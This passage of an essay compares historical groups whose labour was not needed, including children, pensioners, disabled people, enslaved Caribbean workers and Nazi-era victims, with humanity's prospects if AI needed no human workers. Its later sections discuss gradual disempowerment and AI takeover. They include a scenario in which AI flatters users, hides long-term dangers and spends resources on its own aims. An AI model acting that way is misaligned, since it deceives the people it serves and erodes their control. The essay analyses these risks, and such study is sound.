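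Parents also have other reasons to support their children. In *Pricing the Priceless Child*, the sociologist Viviana Zelizer (1994, first published 1985) traces how American children became economically useless but emotionally priceless between the late nineteenth century and the 1930s. In 1896, the parents of a two-year-old killed by a train in Georgia could recover little more than the cost of his burial, because the court thought him too young to earn anything. In 1979, a New York jury awarded $750,000 to the parents of a three-year-old who had died at a dental clinic.

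Children without parents to look after them were less fortunate. Nineteenth-century families often took in a teenager who could work for his keep, but a mother who could not keep her baby had to pay a "baby farmer" to take it. Lunar Flaneur's *Pricing the Priceless Child* (2024), a blogger's summary of the book of that name, says that children too young to work often died. Later, adoptive parents came to prefer infants and even paid for them. Babies were no more useful in 1930 than in 1870, but by 1930 strangers wanted a baby to love.

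Working children did have more influence at home. Whaples cites Carolyn Moehling's study of families in 1917–19, which found that the more children earned, the more their parents spent on the children's clothes. Most children today have less bargaining power than those workers did, but they are better off and have better clothes. Their welfare depends heavily on which parents they have, because a child without wages can't afford to leave cruel ones.

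### What rich countries pay their pensioners

Pensioners differ from children in that almost nobody expects them to work again. Yet the average OECD country spends 8.1% of its GDP on public pensions, up from 6.7% in 2000, according to the OECD's *Public expenditure on pensions*. Greece and Italy spend about 16%, while Ireland and Iceland spend under 3%.

Many economists have attributed this spending to the votes of old people. A 50-year-old worker has already paid decades of pension contributions, which she cannot get back, but all her benefits are still to come. She therefore gains more from a generous pension than a 20-year-old, who has to pay for it throughout his career. If politicians try to please the voter of median age, pensions should become more generous as the median age rises.

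Hollanders and Koster (2010), in *The graying of the median voter*, tested this using data from 30 OECD countries between 1980 and 2005. When the median age rose by a year, pension spending rose by a quarter of a percentage point of GDP. But spending per retiree did not rise, so countries seem to have spent more because they had more pensioners, not because older voters had won higher payments. *Aging and the politics of the welfare state*, which extends the data to 2010, finds no significant effect of the median voter's age on either measure. It does find that pensions were more generous where there were more old people per person of working age, which gives the voting explanation some support.

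Dictatorships also pay pensions. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2002), in *Social Security and Democracy*, compared 90 countries between 1960 and 1990. Full democracies spent about 3.7 percentage points of GDP more on pensions than countries with no democracy at all, but they were also richer and had older populations. Adjusting for these differences eliminated or slightly reversed the gap. A larger elderly population also didn't raise spending any more in democracies than elsewhere.

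Votes may still protect pensioners from cuts, even if they do not explain why pensions are so large. The OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* notes that governments have limited future costs by raising the pension age and by lowering benefits relative to wages for people who have yet to retire. Politicians can cut these future pensions more safely than pensions already being paid.

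Comparing older people with children, who cannot vote, also suggests that votes help. In 1959, 35% of Americans aged 65 or over were officially poor, compared with 27% of children. By 2023 the figures were about 10% and 15%. However, the two groups have roughly equal poverty rates under a broader measure that accounts for medical bills and more kinds of benefits.

Pensions also depend on an understanding between generations, because in most countries today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Hollanders and Koster describe models in which workers do this because they expect the next generation to do the same for them, much like the workmates who collected money for whoever fell ill. In some of these models, people stop contributing once there are too few workers for each pensioner. If AI left the next generation without wages, the understanding could break down much faster.

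Many people also think that pensioners have earned their pensions by working. This belief would protect those who had retired before AI took over, but not people born later, who would never have worked.

### Disabled people

Many disabled people work. In 2024, about 37% of disabled Americans aged 16 to 64 had jobs, roughly half the rate for other Americans. Governments also support those who cannot work, and OECD members spend around 2% of GDP on sickness and disability benefits. But disabled people have fared much worse at other times.

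American states sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century, many of them inmates of institutions for the "feeble-minded". The Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927. In 1939, the Nazi government in Germany began a secret programme to kill disabled patients. Doctors chose the victims using forms that recorded what work each patient could do, and those who could do useful work had a better chance of surviving. By August 1941, doctors and their staff had gassed about 70,000 people.

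Relatives complained, and that month the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings from his pulpit. He warned that the government could go on to kill wounded soldiers and worn-out workers, which appealed to people who were still useful but might not always be. Hitler stopped the gassings within weeks, but staff kept killing patients with drugs and starvation, and the total death toll probably exceeded 200,000. The programme also reflected Nazi beliefs about heredity, so economic uselessness was only part of the reason.

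Barnett and colleagues say that as countries become richer, they consistently spend more on groups such as disabled people. The general trend is real, but money was not enough to prevent abuse. In the 1960s, New York, one of the richest states in the world's richest country, kept about 6,000 people with intellectual disabilities at Willowbrook State School, which it had built for about 4,000. Many lived in filth with hardly anyone to look after them. Conditions began to improve only after journalists filmed the school in 1972 and parents sued the state.

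Disabled people also campaigned for themselves. In 1977 more than 100 of them occupied a government office in San Francisco for over three weeks, until the government signed rules banning organisations that received federal money from discriminating against them. They could not threaten the economy by refusing to work, but officials did not want to be seen dragging people out of wheelchairs.

### Cash grants in South Africa

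South Africa has supported people through mass unemployment more directly than most countries. Its official unemployment rate has been above 30% since 2020 and was well above 20% for years before that. *Give a Man a Fish* (2015), by the anthropologist James Ferguson, describes a system that by then paid cash to more than 30% of the population. In 2012, 11.3 million of its 16 million recipients received money to support children. The government also paid old people and disabled people. In 2020 it added a grant for unemployed adults, which raised coverage to more than 40%.

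Ferguson argues that the grants have reduced poverty where jobs could not, and that people might come to claim a share of their country's wealth because they belong to it, whether or not they work. Nilsen (2021), in *Give James Ferguson a fish*, criticises him for describing these changes without a theory to explain them.

The grants are also small. In 2024 an unemployed adult could get 370 rand a month, about $20, while officials estimated that a person needed 796 rand for food alone. Before 2020 a healthy adult without children normally got nothing, because the government expected him to find work even where there was none. The grants have prevented much hunger, but they would not provide the comfortable life without work that Barnett and colleagues expect for most people.

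Voting rights help to explain how much each group received. The white government began paying old-age pensions to black South Africans in 1944, when almost none of them could vote, but it paid them much less than it paid white pensioners. It equalised the payments only in 1993, the year before the first election in which all adults could vote.

Fear of unrest may also have mattered. The government let the grant for unemployed adults lapse in April 2021. In July, more than 350 people died in riots that began after former president Jacob Zuma was jailed. The government restored the grant later that month.

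### What happened to the samurai

Japan's samurai were a hereditary class of warriors and officials who, with their families, made up about 5 or 6% of the population. They had received stipends, usually in rice, through more than two centuries of peace, although few of them ever fought. The government that took power in 1868 wanted a modern army and began conscripting commoners in 1873. It was spending roughly a third of its revenue on the stipends.

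In 1876 Japan's government replaced samurai stipends with bonds. Samurai with the smallest stipends received bonds worth up to 14 years' income at 7% interest, so they kept up to 98% of their income (14 × 7%). Those with the largest received bonds worth as little as five years' income at 5%, which left them as little as a quarter. The government had already cut the stipends of poor samurai, however, and many could not live on the interest. The price of rice then roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880, so the interest bought about half as much rice.

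Some samurai rebelled. Saigō Takamori, a former leader of the new government, led the largest revolt, which began in the south-west in early 1877. The conscript army crushed it within eight months. Carvalho mentions the samurai as a milder precedent than colonialism, and remarks that highly skilled swordsmen could not defeat conscripted peasants armed with modern rifles and artillery.

Samurai who adapted often did well. They could read and write, many had administrative experience, and the men running the new government were mostly samurai themselves. Former samurai filled many posts as officials, teachers, policemen and officers, while others lost their bonds in failed businesses. Their ability to do other work the country needed protected them better than the bonds, which alone would have left most of them poor.

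### How British landowners kept their wealth

In the 1870s fewer than 5,000 landowners held more than half of England and Wales. They also sat in both houses of Parliament, commanded the army and governed the counties as unpaid magistrates.

Over the next 40 years Britain stopped needing them for this. Professional officers and civil servants took over much of their work, and elected councils replaced the magistrates in county government in 1889. Cheap American grain also cut the rents they lived on. In 1911 the House of Lords, where the richest of them sat, lost its power to block most laws.

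Voters could now tax landowners heavily. The top tax rate on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% in 1949. Owners sold millions of acres and demolished more than a thousand country houses. But many had moved money into shares or owned land under growing cities, and some passed on their estates early to avoid the tax. By one recent estimate, the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30% of England.

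The economists Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins traced rare surnames through English records of wealth at death from 1858 to 2012. They estimated that at least 70% of a rich family's relative advantage passed from one generation to the next. At 70%, about a quarter would remain after four generations. They studied rich families in general, not displaced elites in particular, but tracing surnames counts the families that lost their money as well as the famous ones that kept it.

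Property protected British landowners long after they lost political power, which is encouraging for anyone who might own part of the AI economy. But they lost power gradually, in a country where millions of people also owned something and wanted the law to protect it. Russian landowners lost their estates within months of the 1917 revolution, because the new government did not recognise their property rights and peasants took the land.

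### Whether it matters that others were needed

Children, pensioners and displaced elites lived among people whose work was needed, and relied on them for protection. Carvalho argues that owners, skilled people and workers have depended on one another throughout history, and that AI and robots could end this dependence.

| Group | Main protection | People who upheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Their parents' love and their expected future work | Parents with wages, and taxpayers who paid for schools |
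| Pensioners | Votes, savings and a claim based on past work | Workers who expected pensions themselves |
| Disabled people | Relatives, the law and their own campaigns | Voters, taxpayers and carers |
| South Africans on grants | Votes and fear of unrest | Taxpayers with jobs |
| Samurai | Education, contacts and bonds | Employers, and farmers who paid the land tax |
| British landowners | Property | Tenants who paid rent, and courts and police |

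This is a serious objection to using them as evidence about AI. A mother who loses her job still loves her child as much, but has less to give. If AI replaced nearly everyone outside a small group of owners, love between relatives would reliably help only the owners' families. If 10,000 people controlled the AI and each provided for 100 relatives and friends, they would be looking after a million people, or about one in 8,000 of the world's population.

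But the objection does not explain why useful people support those who are not. A father feeds his baby even though the baby has no bargaining power, and taxpayers who fund care for severely disabled strangers get little in return. When people have more than they need, they often give some to others who cannot demand it. The owners of an AI economy might do so too.

Supporting everyone would probably cost the owners of AI very little. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if output rose tenfold and American tax revenue rose with it, the government could pay every adult over $150,000 a year. Revenue would rise that much only if the government could still tax the owners. They think it could, because rich people have failed to stop redistribution in today's democracies. But rich people today still depend on employees, soldiers and officials, so their failure is weak evidence that a government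 could tax owners who needed no such people.

A smaller group of owners would also make the outcome less predictable. Suppose 60% of people would choose to support those who cannot work. In an election with a million voters drawn at random, support would almost certainly win. If one person drawn at random decided, there would be a 40% chance of no support. People who fight their way to the top may well be less generous than average, which would make the odds worse.

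## Slavery, forced labour and mass killing: what being needed did and did not prevent

Caribbean sugar planters depended on enslaved people for nearly everything they sold, yet few people in history have lived worse than those who cut the cane. Anyone who says that humanity would be in its worst position ever if it were no longer needed has to compare that position with the lives of these enslaved people, and with the fate of prisoners and minorities killed by governments that were short of workers.

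### Why scarce workers may lose their freedom

In the sixteenth century the rulers of Moscow fought long wars and paid many of their soldiers with land. The land was worth little without peasants to farm it, and peasants kept leaving for better soil in newly conquered territory. By the middle of the seventeenth century the government had taken away their right to move. The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, drew on this history to hypothesize that, in general, free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together, although any two can.

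Suppose a family can grow 10 sacks of grain on land that anyone may take. A landowner has to pay a hired family 10 sacks, or it will leave to farm for itself, so he keeps nothing. If the law ties the family to his estate and the family needs 4 sacks to live, he can take the other 6. But if the population grows until an additional family adds only 4 sacks to the harvest, hired workers cost no more than serfs, and he can live on rent from his land. Domar concluded that serfs in such a crowded country would become free "provided they stay poor".

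He admitted that scarcity was not enough, because a government also had to be willing to bind the peasants. England's government did not restore serfdom after the Black Death, perhaps because landowners who had lost most of their peasants wanted those on other estates to be free to move. Klein and Ogilvie tested his idea on Bohemia and concluded that economic conditions, along with politics, helped shape serfdom there.

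If Domar was right, AI that made labour plentiful would remove one of the oldest reasons for enslaving people. Nobody would pay guards to hold a translator if a computer could do the work for 10 cents an hour. The few people machines could not yet replace would be in more danger, because a ruler who depended on a few thousand chip engineers would have a strong reason to stop them from leaving. Someone with no use for people's work may still want to drive them off their land, as the colonists in Tasmania did.

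### When scarcity leads to force and when it leads to higher pay

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, try to explain why scarcity freed some workers and bound others. In their model, an employer can spend money on "guns", which stand for guards, friendly courts and anything else that makes it costly to refuse a job. The worker then compares the job with what he would have if he refused it:

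value of refusing = what he could get elsewhere − punishment for refusing

If a man could earn 6 in a town but his employer can make leaving cost him 4, he will accept any job worth more than 2.

A fall in population affects coercion in two opposite ways. Crops become more expensive, so a worker's effort is worth more and his employer gains more by using force. But towns and other employers also offer him more, which makes force less worthwhile. Coercion increases only if labour scarcity raises the price of what workers produce by more than it raises what they could get elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this explains the second serfdom, because the fall in eastern Europe's population probably raised grain prices more than it improved peasants' other opportunities.

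The model also implies that being more useful can make a coerced worker worse off. A more productive employer gains more from force and so uses more of it. An employer also has more reason to coerce a worker who gets better at his forced job, while skills the worker could use elsewhere protect him.

### Caribbean sugar before and after 1807

Britain's ban on the slave trade in 1807 made enslaved people harder to replace. Until then, a planter in Jamaica or Trinidad could buy another worker from a slave ship. Afterwards he had to rely on the enslaved people already in the colonies and on their children.

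By one estimate, ships had brought about 1.7 million Africans to Britain's Caribbean colonies, but fewer than 800,000 enslaved people were living there in 1810. Paton (2007), in *Enslaved women and slavery before and after 1807*, writes that planters had shown little interest in women as mothers and seem to have preferred buying adults to paying for children's upbringing. The Jamaican planter Thomas Thistlewood recorded 121 live births in his diaries over 37 years. At least 51 died before they were seven, and only 15 are known to have reached that age.

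The ease of replacing workers may explain part of this, but it cannot explain all of it. American planters could also buy Africans until 1808, but by 1807 the United States had more than three times as many Black people as it had ever imported. Most of them grew tobacco, rice, cotton or food, whereas about 60% of enslaved people in the British Caribbean worked on sugar estates. Morgan attributes Jamaica's failure to maintain its enslaved population to poor diet and the harsh routine of sugar work, made worse by disease.

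As a ban on the slave trade became likely, some planters and colonial governments began to encourage births. They paid mothers whose babies survived a month and gave lighter work to women in late pregnancy. From 1792, Jamaican law exempted women with six living children from hard labour. The enslaved population of the British Caribbean still fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834, or about 0.6% a year (Higman, 1986, *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century*). Before 1807, deaths would have reduced the population faster than this if there had been no new arrivals.

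Historians disagree about whether treatment improved. In *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, Ward (2022) separates people born in Africa from those born on the island. He finds that deaths exceeded births mainly because the last Africans to arrive were growing old. By the late 1820s the Jamaican-born population was replacing itself, and many more infants and young children were surviving. Ward concludes that owners were looking after their property for the long term, since a baby could not do much work for years.

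Paton emphasises the adult workers. Jamaica's exports fell less than its enslaved population did, so each worker was producing more, with few technical improvements to make the work easier. In Trinidad and the other newer sugar colonies, owners who could no longer buy people moved those they had into sugar, the most punishing crop. The enslaved population there fell by 19% between 1810 and 1830, while the share working in sugar rose from 55% to 71%.

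One Jamaican estate, Mesopotamia, stopped buying Africans 15 years before the slave trade was banned, because its owner disapproved of the trade. Brasenose College's *Research Sketch* describes findings from the estate's records of 1,099 people. The estate sent more women to the cane fields, and women who arrived after 1792 had a risk of death about 55% to 75% higher than women who arrived earlier. Working continuously in the fields shortened a person's life on the estate by about 30%. These figures come from a single estate, and Forster and Smith's *Surviving Slavery* found no similar increase in risk for men.

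Ward and Paton may both be right. When planters could not buy replacements, they had more reason to keep children alive and to work adults harder. This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, because the ban made each worker more valuable without giving her anywhere else to go.

The concessions to mothers did not last. In 1834 Britain replaced slavery with "apprenticeship", under which adults still had to work for their former owners but young children were free. Many planters then tried to send women with six or more children back to the fields. They probably saw less reason to reward mothers whose babies would no longer belong to them. In 1836 four such women on one Jamaican estate refused to go, and a magistrate sent three to solitary confinement. After they refused again, he sentenced two to hard labour and the treadmill.

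### Soviet prisoners before and after Germany needed them

Germany captured about 3.35 million Soviet soldiers in the second half of 1941. Its leaders expected to win quickly, regarded the prisoners as racially and politically dangerous, and at first did not plan to bring them to Germany to work. The army kept many of them in open fields with almost no food. In October, almost 5,000 of them died every day, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

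That month a shortage of workers began to threaten the German war effort, and the leadership decided to put the prisoners to work. The museum's page on an army leaflet, *Labor Deployment of Soviet Prisoners of War*, describes how the army told camp commanders and businesses in December to restore the prisoners' strength "in the interest of the economy". They were to heat the prisoners' quarters, dry their clothes and divide the hot meal into two servings, but the leaflet did not increase the ration. Many commanders and businesses ignored the leaflet, after years of propaganda that these men were subhuman. About 400,000 prisoners died in November and December, after the decision to put them to work.

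By February 1942, about 2 million of the 3.4 million Soviet soldiers Germany had captured were dead, an average of roughly 250,000 deaths a month. About 1.3 million more died before the war ended in May 1945, or roughly 33,000 a month, out of the 3.7 million who were still alive in February 1942 or were captured later. The museum's *Forced Labor* credits the slightly better rations that Hitler authorised in January 1942 with containing the death rate. But there were also fewer prisoners left, the weakest had already died, and the winter ended.

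Germany's need for the prisoners' labour therefore probably saved many lives, but only after most of the first captives had died. It also exposed prisoners to new dangers. Death rates rose sharply again in 1943 and 1944 among men mining coal and building roads for Germany, and NS-Dokumentationszentrum München, a museum on the Nazi period, attributes more than a million deaths to hard labour.

British and American prisoners fared far better, although Germany had no greater need for their work. About 4% of them died. Britain and the United States held German prisoners and could have retaliated, and Nazi leaders did not consider British and American soldiers racially inferior. These two reasons are hard to separate, but either could protect people whose work nobody needed.

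### Killing workers during a labour shortage

In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states and part of Belarus for Germany, asked Berlin whether to kill all Jews there regardless of economic needs, such as the army's demand for skilled workers. In a reply of 18 December, which Yad Vashem has published, Berlin said that officials should, in principle, disregard economic considerations.

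Earlier that month, in a letter published as *Lohse Orders Halt to Killing of Jewish Skilled Workers*, Lohse had asked for an end to the killing of Jewish workers in arms factories and repair shops whom the army could not replace "at present". He was asking for a delay until the army could replace them. In occupied Poland, the army had arranged to use Jewish workers so that it could send Poles to work in Germany. In 1942, General von Ginant complained in *The Removal of the Jews From Industrial Production* that the SS was taking these workers away without warning and delaying military production.

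Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, replied in October. In his letter, published as *Jewish Labor during the Holocaust*, he ordered many of the remaining workers into concentration camps, from which the SS would supply the army. He wrote that Jews were eventually to disappear from these camps too. On 3 and 4 November 1943, the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in the Lublin district, many of whom had been making uniforms and other goods for the German forces.

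Work delayed some deaths. The Łódź ghetto produced clothing for the German army and lasted until August 1944, longer than any other large ghetto in Poland. The Germans then sent more than 60,000 of its people to Auschwitz. They killed most on arrival but selected some for further labour, and a few thousand survived the war.

Germany also had other people to exploit. By 1944 more than 7 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working there, most of them against their will, so killing Jewish workers harmed the war economy less than it might have done. But Jewish workers were hard to replace in 1942, as the generals kept pointing out. Hitler changed his policy on Soviet prisoners that year because he needed workers, yet in the same year the SS killed millions of Jews in occupied Poland. The Nazi leaders treated the two groups differently because they regarded killing Jews as an aim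 of the war.

The SS failed to keep prisoners alive even when it planned to use their labour. It had intended to put concentration camp inmates to work in the arms industry in 1942, but between 8.5% and 10.6% of them died each month in the second half of that year, according to figures from Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte. At 10% a month, fewer than three in ten would have survived a year. The planners in Berlin needed workers, but the guards who beat prisoners to death did not have to find replacements.

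### Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement that ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, depended on human labour as much as any modern government has. It emptied the cities, abolished money and sent almost everyone to grow rice or dig canals by hand. It wanted three tonnes of rice per hectare, about three times the usual harvest. Yet between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people were executed or died of hunger, disease or overwork.

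Many of the dead had skills Cambodia badly needed. The Khmer Rouge killed doctors, engineers and teachers because it thought educated people were loyal to the old society. It also murdered ethnic Vietnamese and members of the Muslim Cham minority. Local officials were afraid to admit they had missed their targets, so they reported harvests that did not exist and sent away rice their own workers needed.

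Cadres told people from the cities, "To keep you is no gain, to lose you is no loss." This was false because the regime needed workers to grow rice. At least until the harvest fails, a ruler's beliefs about whom he needs can matter more than whom he actually needs.

### Whether destructive regimes defeat themselves

Kulveit and colleagues accept that human societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They argue that even the worst of these systems relied on people, so people kept some influence, and systems that did not meet basic needs eventually collapsed. They think destructive ideologies were limited in a similar way, because an ideology needs living believers to spread it, and a community ruined by its ideology tends to lose out to others. An ideology hostile to people in general was therefore unlikely to survive long enough to do all the harm it could.

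Such systems do not always collapse when they fail to meet basic needs. Tens of millions of Chinese people starved between 1959 and 1961, after the Communist Party forced farmers into giant communes, and the party still governs China. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands. But China's government did change its policies. By 1962 it had imported grain and let many families farm small plots again, partly because it could not feed its cities without the farmers.

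The Nazi and Khmer Rouge governments fell to foreign armies. German soldiers and officials mostly kept obeying until Allied troops reached them, and a group of officers tried and failed to kill Hitler in July 1944. After the Khmer Rouge raided Vietnamese villages, Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and took the capital within two weeks.

These defeats came only after millions of people had died in each case, but they partly support the argument about ideologies because both governments had weakened themselves. The Khmer Rouge had killed many of its own officers, and some who escaped returned with the Vietnamese army. Germany had murdered skilled workers and driven out scientists, although it would probably have lost anyway to enemies with far more people and industry.

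Slavery did not usually end because it had stopped paying either. Domar explains why an owner might keep slaves even if free workers produced more. In his account, the owner will free them only if

free worker's output − slave's output > free worker's wage − cost of keeping a slave

If a free worker produces 12 and costs 10, while a slave produces 10 and costs 4, an owner who frees a slave and employs him for wages gains 2 in output but pays 6 more. Ending slavery would therefore make the country richer but the owner poorer.

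The economies of Britain's Caribbean colonies were still generally growing before Parliament abolished slavery there. Campaigners in Britain had been demanding reform since the 1780s. In December 1831, thousands of enslaved Jamaicans revolted and damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates. Soldiers and militiamen reportedly killed around 500 people. Ward writes that Parliament voted for abolition in 1833 to prevent more disorder. Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation and the enslaved people nothing.

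Enslaved people also did much to end slavery elsewhere. In Haiti, where they made up nearly nine-tenths of the population, they rose in 1791 and eventually defeated a French army weakened by yellow fever. In the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands fled to the Union side, and about 180,000 Black men served in its army. These actions were effective in large part because planters depended on enslaved people. A field hand who ran away stopped growing cotton for the South and could dig trenches for the North.

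Reliance on people has therefore limited cruelty slowly and unreliably, and often only with outside help. It also protected a regime's supporters much better than its victims. Germany's leaders kept their own civilians fed for most of the Second World War, partly by taking food from occupied countries. But this reliance did prevent regimes from destroying everyone, since they would have had no soldiers left.

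Today, a movement that wanted most people dead would have to recruit people, many of whom would be among its intended victims or love someone who was. If AI systems could write its propaganda, run its factories and guard its leaders, it might need only a handful of believers, or none. Killing people would also no longer weaken the movement against its rivals, so competition would no longer tend to eliminate it.

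Such an ideology might not take hold. Racism and paranoia spread partly because they appeal to human fears, which AI systems may not share, and an AI might refuse to help. Other states could intervene if their own AI was strong enough. But Vietnam could invade Cambodia only because the Khmer Rouge controlled a single country. If people lost control everywhere, no human government would be left to intervene.

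### An enslaved, a conquered and an unneeded population

The table compares humanity with enslaved people in the British Caribbean and with Aboriginal Tasmanians, whose land the colonists wanted more than their labour. The entries for these two groups rest on historical evidence, but every entry for humanity is conjecture and assumes that AI needs nobody, not even the people who built it.

| Measure | Enslaved people in the British Caribbean (evidence) | Aboriginal Tasmanians (evidence) | Humanity, if AI needed no one (conjecture) |
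|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power | Little, but owners lost money when people fled, worked slowly or revolted | Almost none from labour, and some from fighting until the early 1830s | None from labour, and perhaps some from sabotage at first |
| Welfare | Forced labour, violence and early death | Killing, disease and exile | Anything from great comfort to extinction |
| Outside help | British campaigners and Parliament, after decades | Very little until most had died | None from other people, and possibly some from other AI systems |
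| Chance of recovery | Freedom in 1838, and their descendants now govern most of the islands | Their descendants have regained some land but lost the original languages | Unknown, and possibly none |

Humanity would probably have the least bargaining power of the three. People might live far more comfortably than a field worker on Mesopotamia, whose owner needed her badly, or they might fare worse. We can't tell from the historical columns which is more likely. If a few people controlled the AI, humanity's position in the last column would be somewhat better, because those few might quarrel and seek allies among everyone else.

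The most important difference may be how far people could recover after losing their rights. When apprenticeship ended in 1838, planters still needed workers, so former slaves could choose between employers or refuse a particular job, and many women and children left the cane fields. To regain control over labour, planters in Trinidad and British Guiana brought in workers from India on contracts that left them little more freedom than slaves had had. This made the freed people easier to replace and reduced their new bargaining power, but they could still withhold their work. If people regained their legal rights in an economy that ran without them, they would not regain that bargaining power.

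## What could protect people who are not needed: ownership, law, votes and aligned AI

In the bargaining example, people whose work added almost nothing still received 307 units a year if they owned shares in the AI and the ruler respected their ownership. Some researchers expect something similar in reality, with machines doing the work and people living on the income the machines produce.

### Who would own the machines

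Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could still receive income after they stopped earning wages. If AI systems earned no wages either, all income would go to the human owners of capital, such as machines, land and companies. If AI systems did earn wages, competition would probably push their pay down to what they cost to run, because companies can quickly build more computers. If their pay stayed high, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people. Owners would not need to understand the economy, since AI could invest for them.

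Davidson adds that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he expects power to become very concentrated, but he doubts that everyone would lose it. He guesses that, if researchers have solved alignment, this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson calls his notes "very rough" and spent only a couple of days on them. Even if he is right that people would still receive all the income, those who own nothing would gain little from it.

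Many people have no wealth. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes. A house in Kansas City plays no part in making robots, computers or energy, so automation would not make it much more productive. Many of the newest AI companies are private, so ordinary savers cannot buy their shares directly.

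Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the figure for income might reach 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

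They expect the gap to keep growing because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. If two families start with equal wealth, and one fortune grows by 10% a year and the other by 8%, the first family will be more than six times as rich after a century. In the past, workers gained when the rich built up capital. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so each additional hammer earned its owner less, while workers became more valuable. Workers would no longer gain in this way if robots could swing the hammers. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines with cheap labour.

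Trammell and Patel conclude that unless the rich become far more generous, only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital or the income from it could prevent extreme inequality. Such a tax would be hard to maintain, because owners could move their wealth to any country that did not adopt it. About 140 countries and territories agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax for large companies, but in 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from much of it.

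Rudolf Laine, who helped name the intelligence curse, worries less about poverty than about a society in which nobody can rise. Today a rich investor has to find talented people and persuade them to work for him, which is why founders with little money sometimes beat richer rivals. Once investors can run as many copies of the best AI worker as they can afford, people without capital would lose their main way of acquiring it. They might live comfortably on state payments, but the families who were rich when AI arrived could remain at the top of society indefinitely.

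### Whether owners could keep their property

All of this assumes that people could still live on the earth and enforce their claims to it. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that one of the unstated assumptions behind Trammell and Patel's forecast is that the world will continue to support humanity.

Duvenaud thinks property rights might not last. In his interview with Wiblin, he points out that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who had once owned everything became figureheads. People who owned an AI economy would be in a similar position, because they would neither produce its wealth nor make its decisions.

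He expects the early years to be pleasant, with cheap goods, excellent services and perhaps luxury apartments for everyone. The danger would come after the machine economy had doubled so many times that land or energy became scarce. If a few dozen people lived on one acre, the same sunlight and power might run millions of virtual beings instead, and the government might come to see the people's way of life as "criminally decadent".

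Competition for land already works this way on a small scale. American cropland rents for about $160 an acre a year, while solar companies often offer $1,000 or more. That offer benefits farmers who own their land and hurts only those who rent. Scarcity alone would therefore make Duvenaud's landowners richer. They would lose their acre only if someone taxed it heavily or seized it, so his argument depends on who controls the government. His example of the aristocracy also supports a milder conclusion than his, since many British landowners stayed rich after losing their dominance. Duvenaud says this is one of the fuzzier parts of his argument and that he has no "slam-dunk story".

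Davidson replies that competition gives nobody a reason to let AI own things. An owner can tell his AI to make as much money as possible without ever checking in with him, and it will compete just as well as an AI that keeps its earnings. He also doubts that the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power. They could ask a truthful AI whether they were losing it, and they are few enough to agree to stop it.

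Davidson then tries to make the best case against his own view, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers in several rival blocs. People prefer AI that flatters them and does not mention long-term dangers. They gradually come to think it reasonable for AI to spend resources on its own aims, partly because that belief justifies what they are already doing. Those who object use AI less, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Nobody seizes anything, and no small group can stop the process.

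Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80%, where doom means the destruction of almost everything he values, whether or not everyone has died. The figure covers more than gradual disempowerment, because he thinks the most likely future is one where people gradually lose some influence and then either alignment fails or AI takes over quickly. He says his estimate would fall to 5 or 10% if he counted a competitive world of flourishing non-human beings as a good outcome.

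### Laws and votes without anyone to enforce them

Owners rely on courts, which need someone to carry out their orders. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia defied the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. Six years later soldiers forced the Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 Cherokee died. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used troops to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered the school to admit them. President Dwight Eisenhower sent about 1,000 soldiers, who escorted the students in.

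Voting rights depend on enforcement in the same way. The US constitution has banned racial discrimination in voting since 1870, but southern states found ways around the ban, such as literacy tests. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The federal government did little to stop this until the 1960s. Planters needed black workers throughout those years, so people can lose the vote even while others depend on their labour.

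AI could make enforcement more reliable. An AI trained to uphold the constitution might have admitted the nine students without waiting for a president to act. But it would protect people only until someone with the power to retrain it decided to end that protection, and citizens would need some way to stop that person.

Duvenaud expects votes to lose their force even if elections continue. He thinks politicians will promise to protect jobs from AI, but a country that slowed automation would fall behind its rivals, so whoever won would break the promise. He notes that nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. But voters have blocked other useful technologies. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011, and their governments complied. Italy could buy electricity from France, though, while a country would find it much harder to give up a technology its defence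 depended on.

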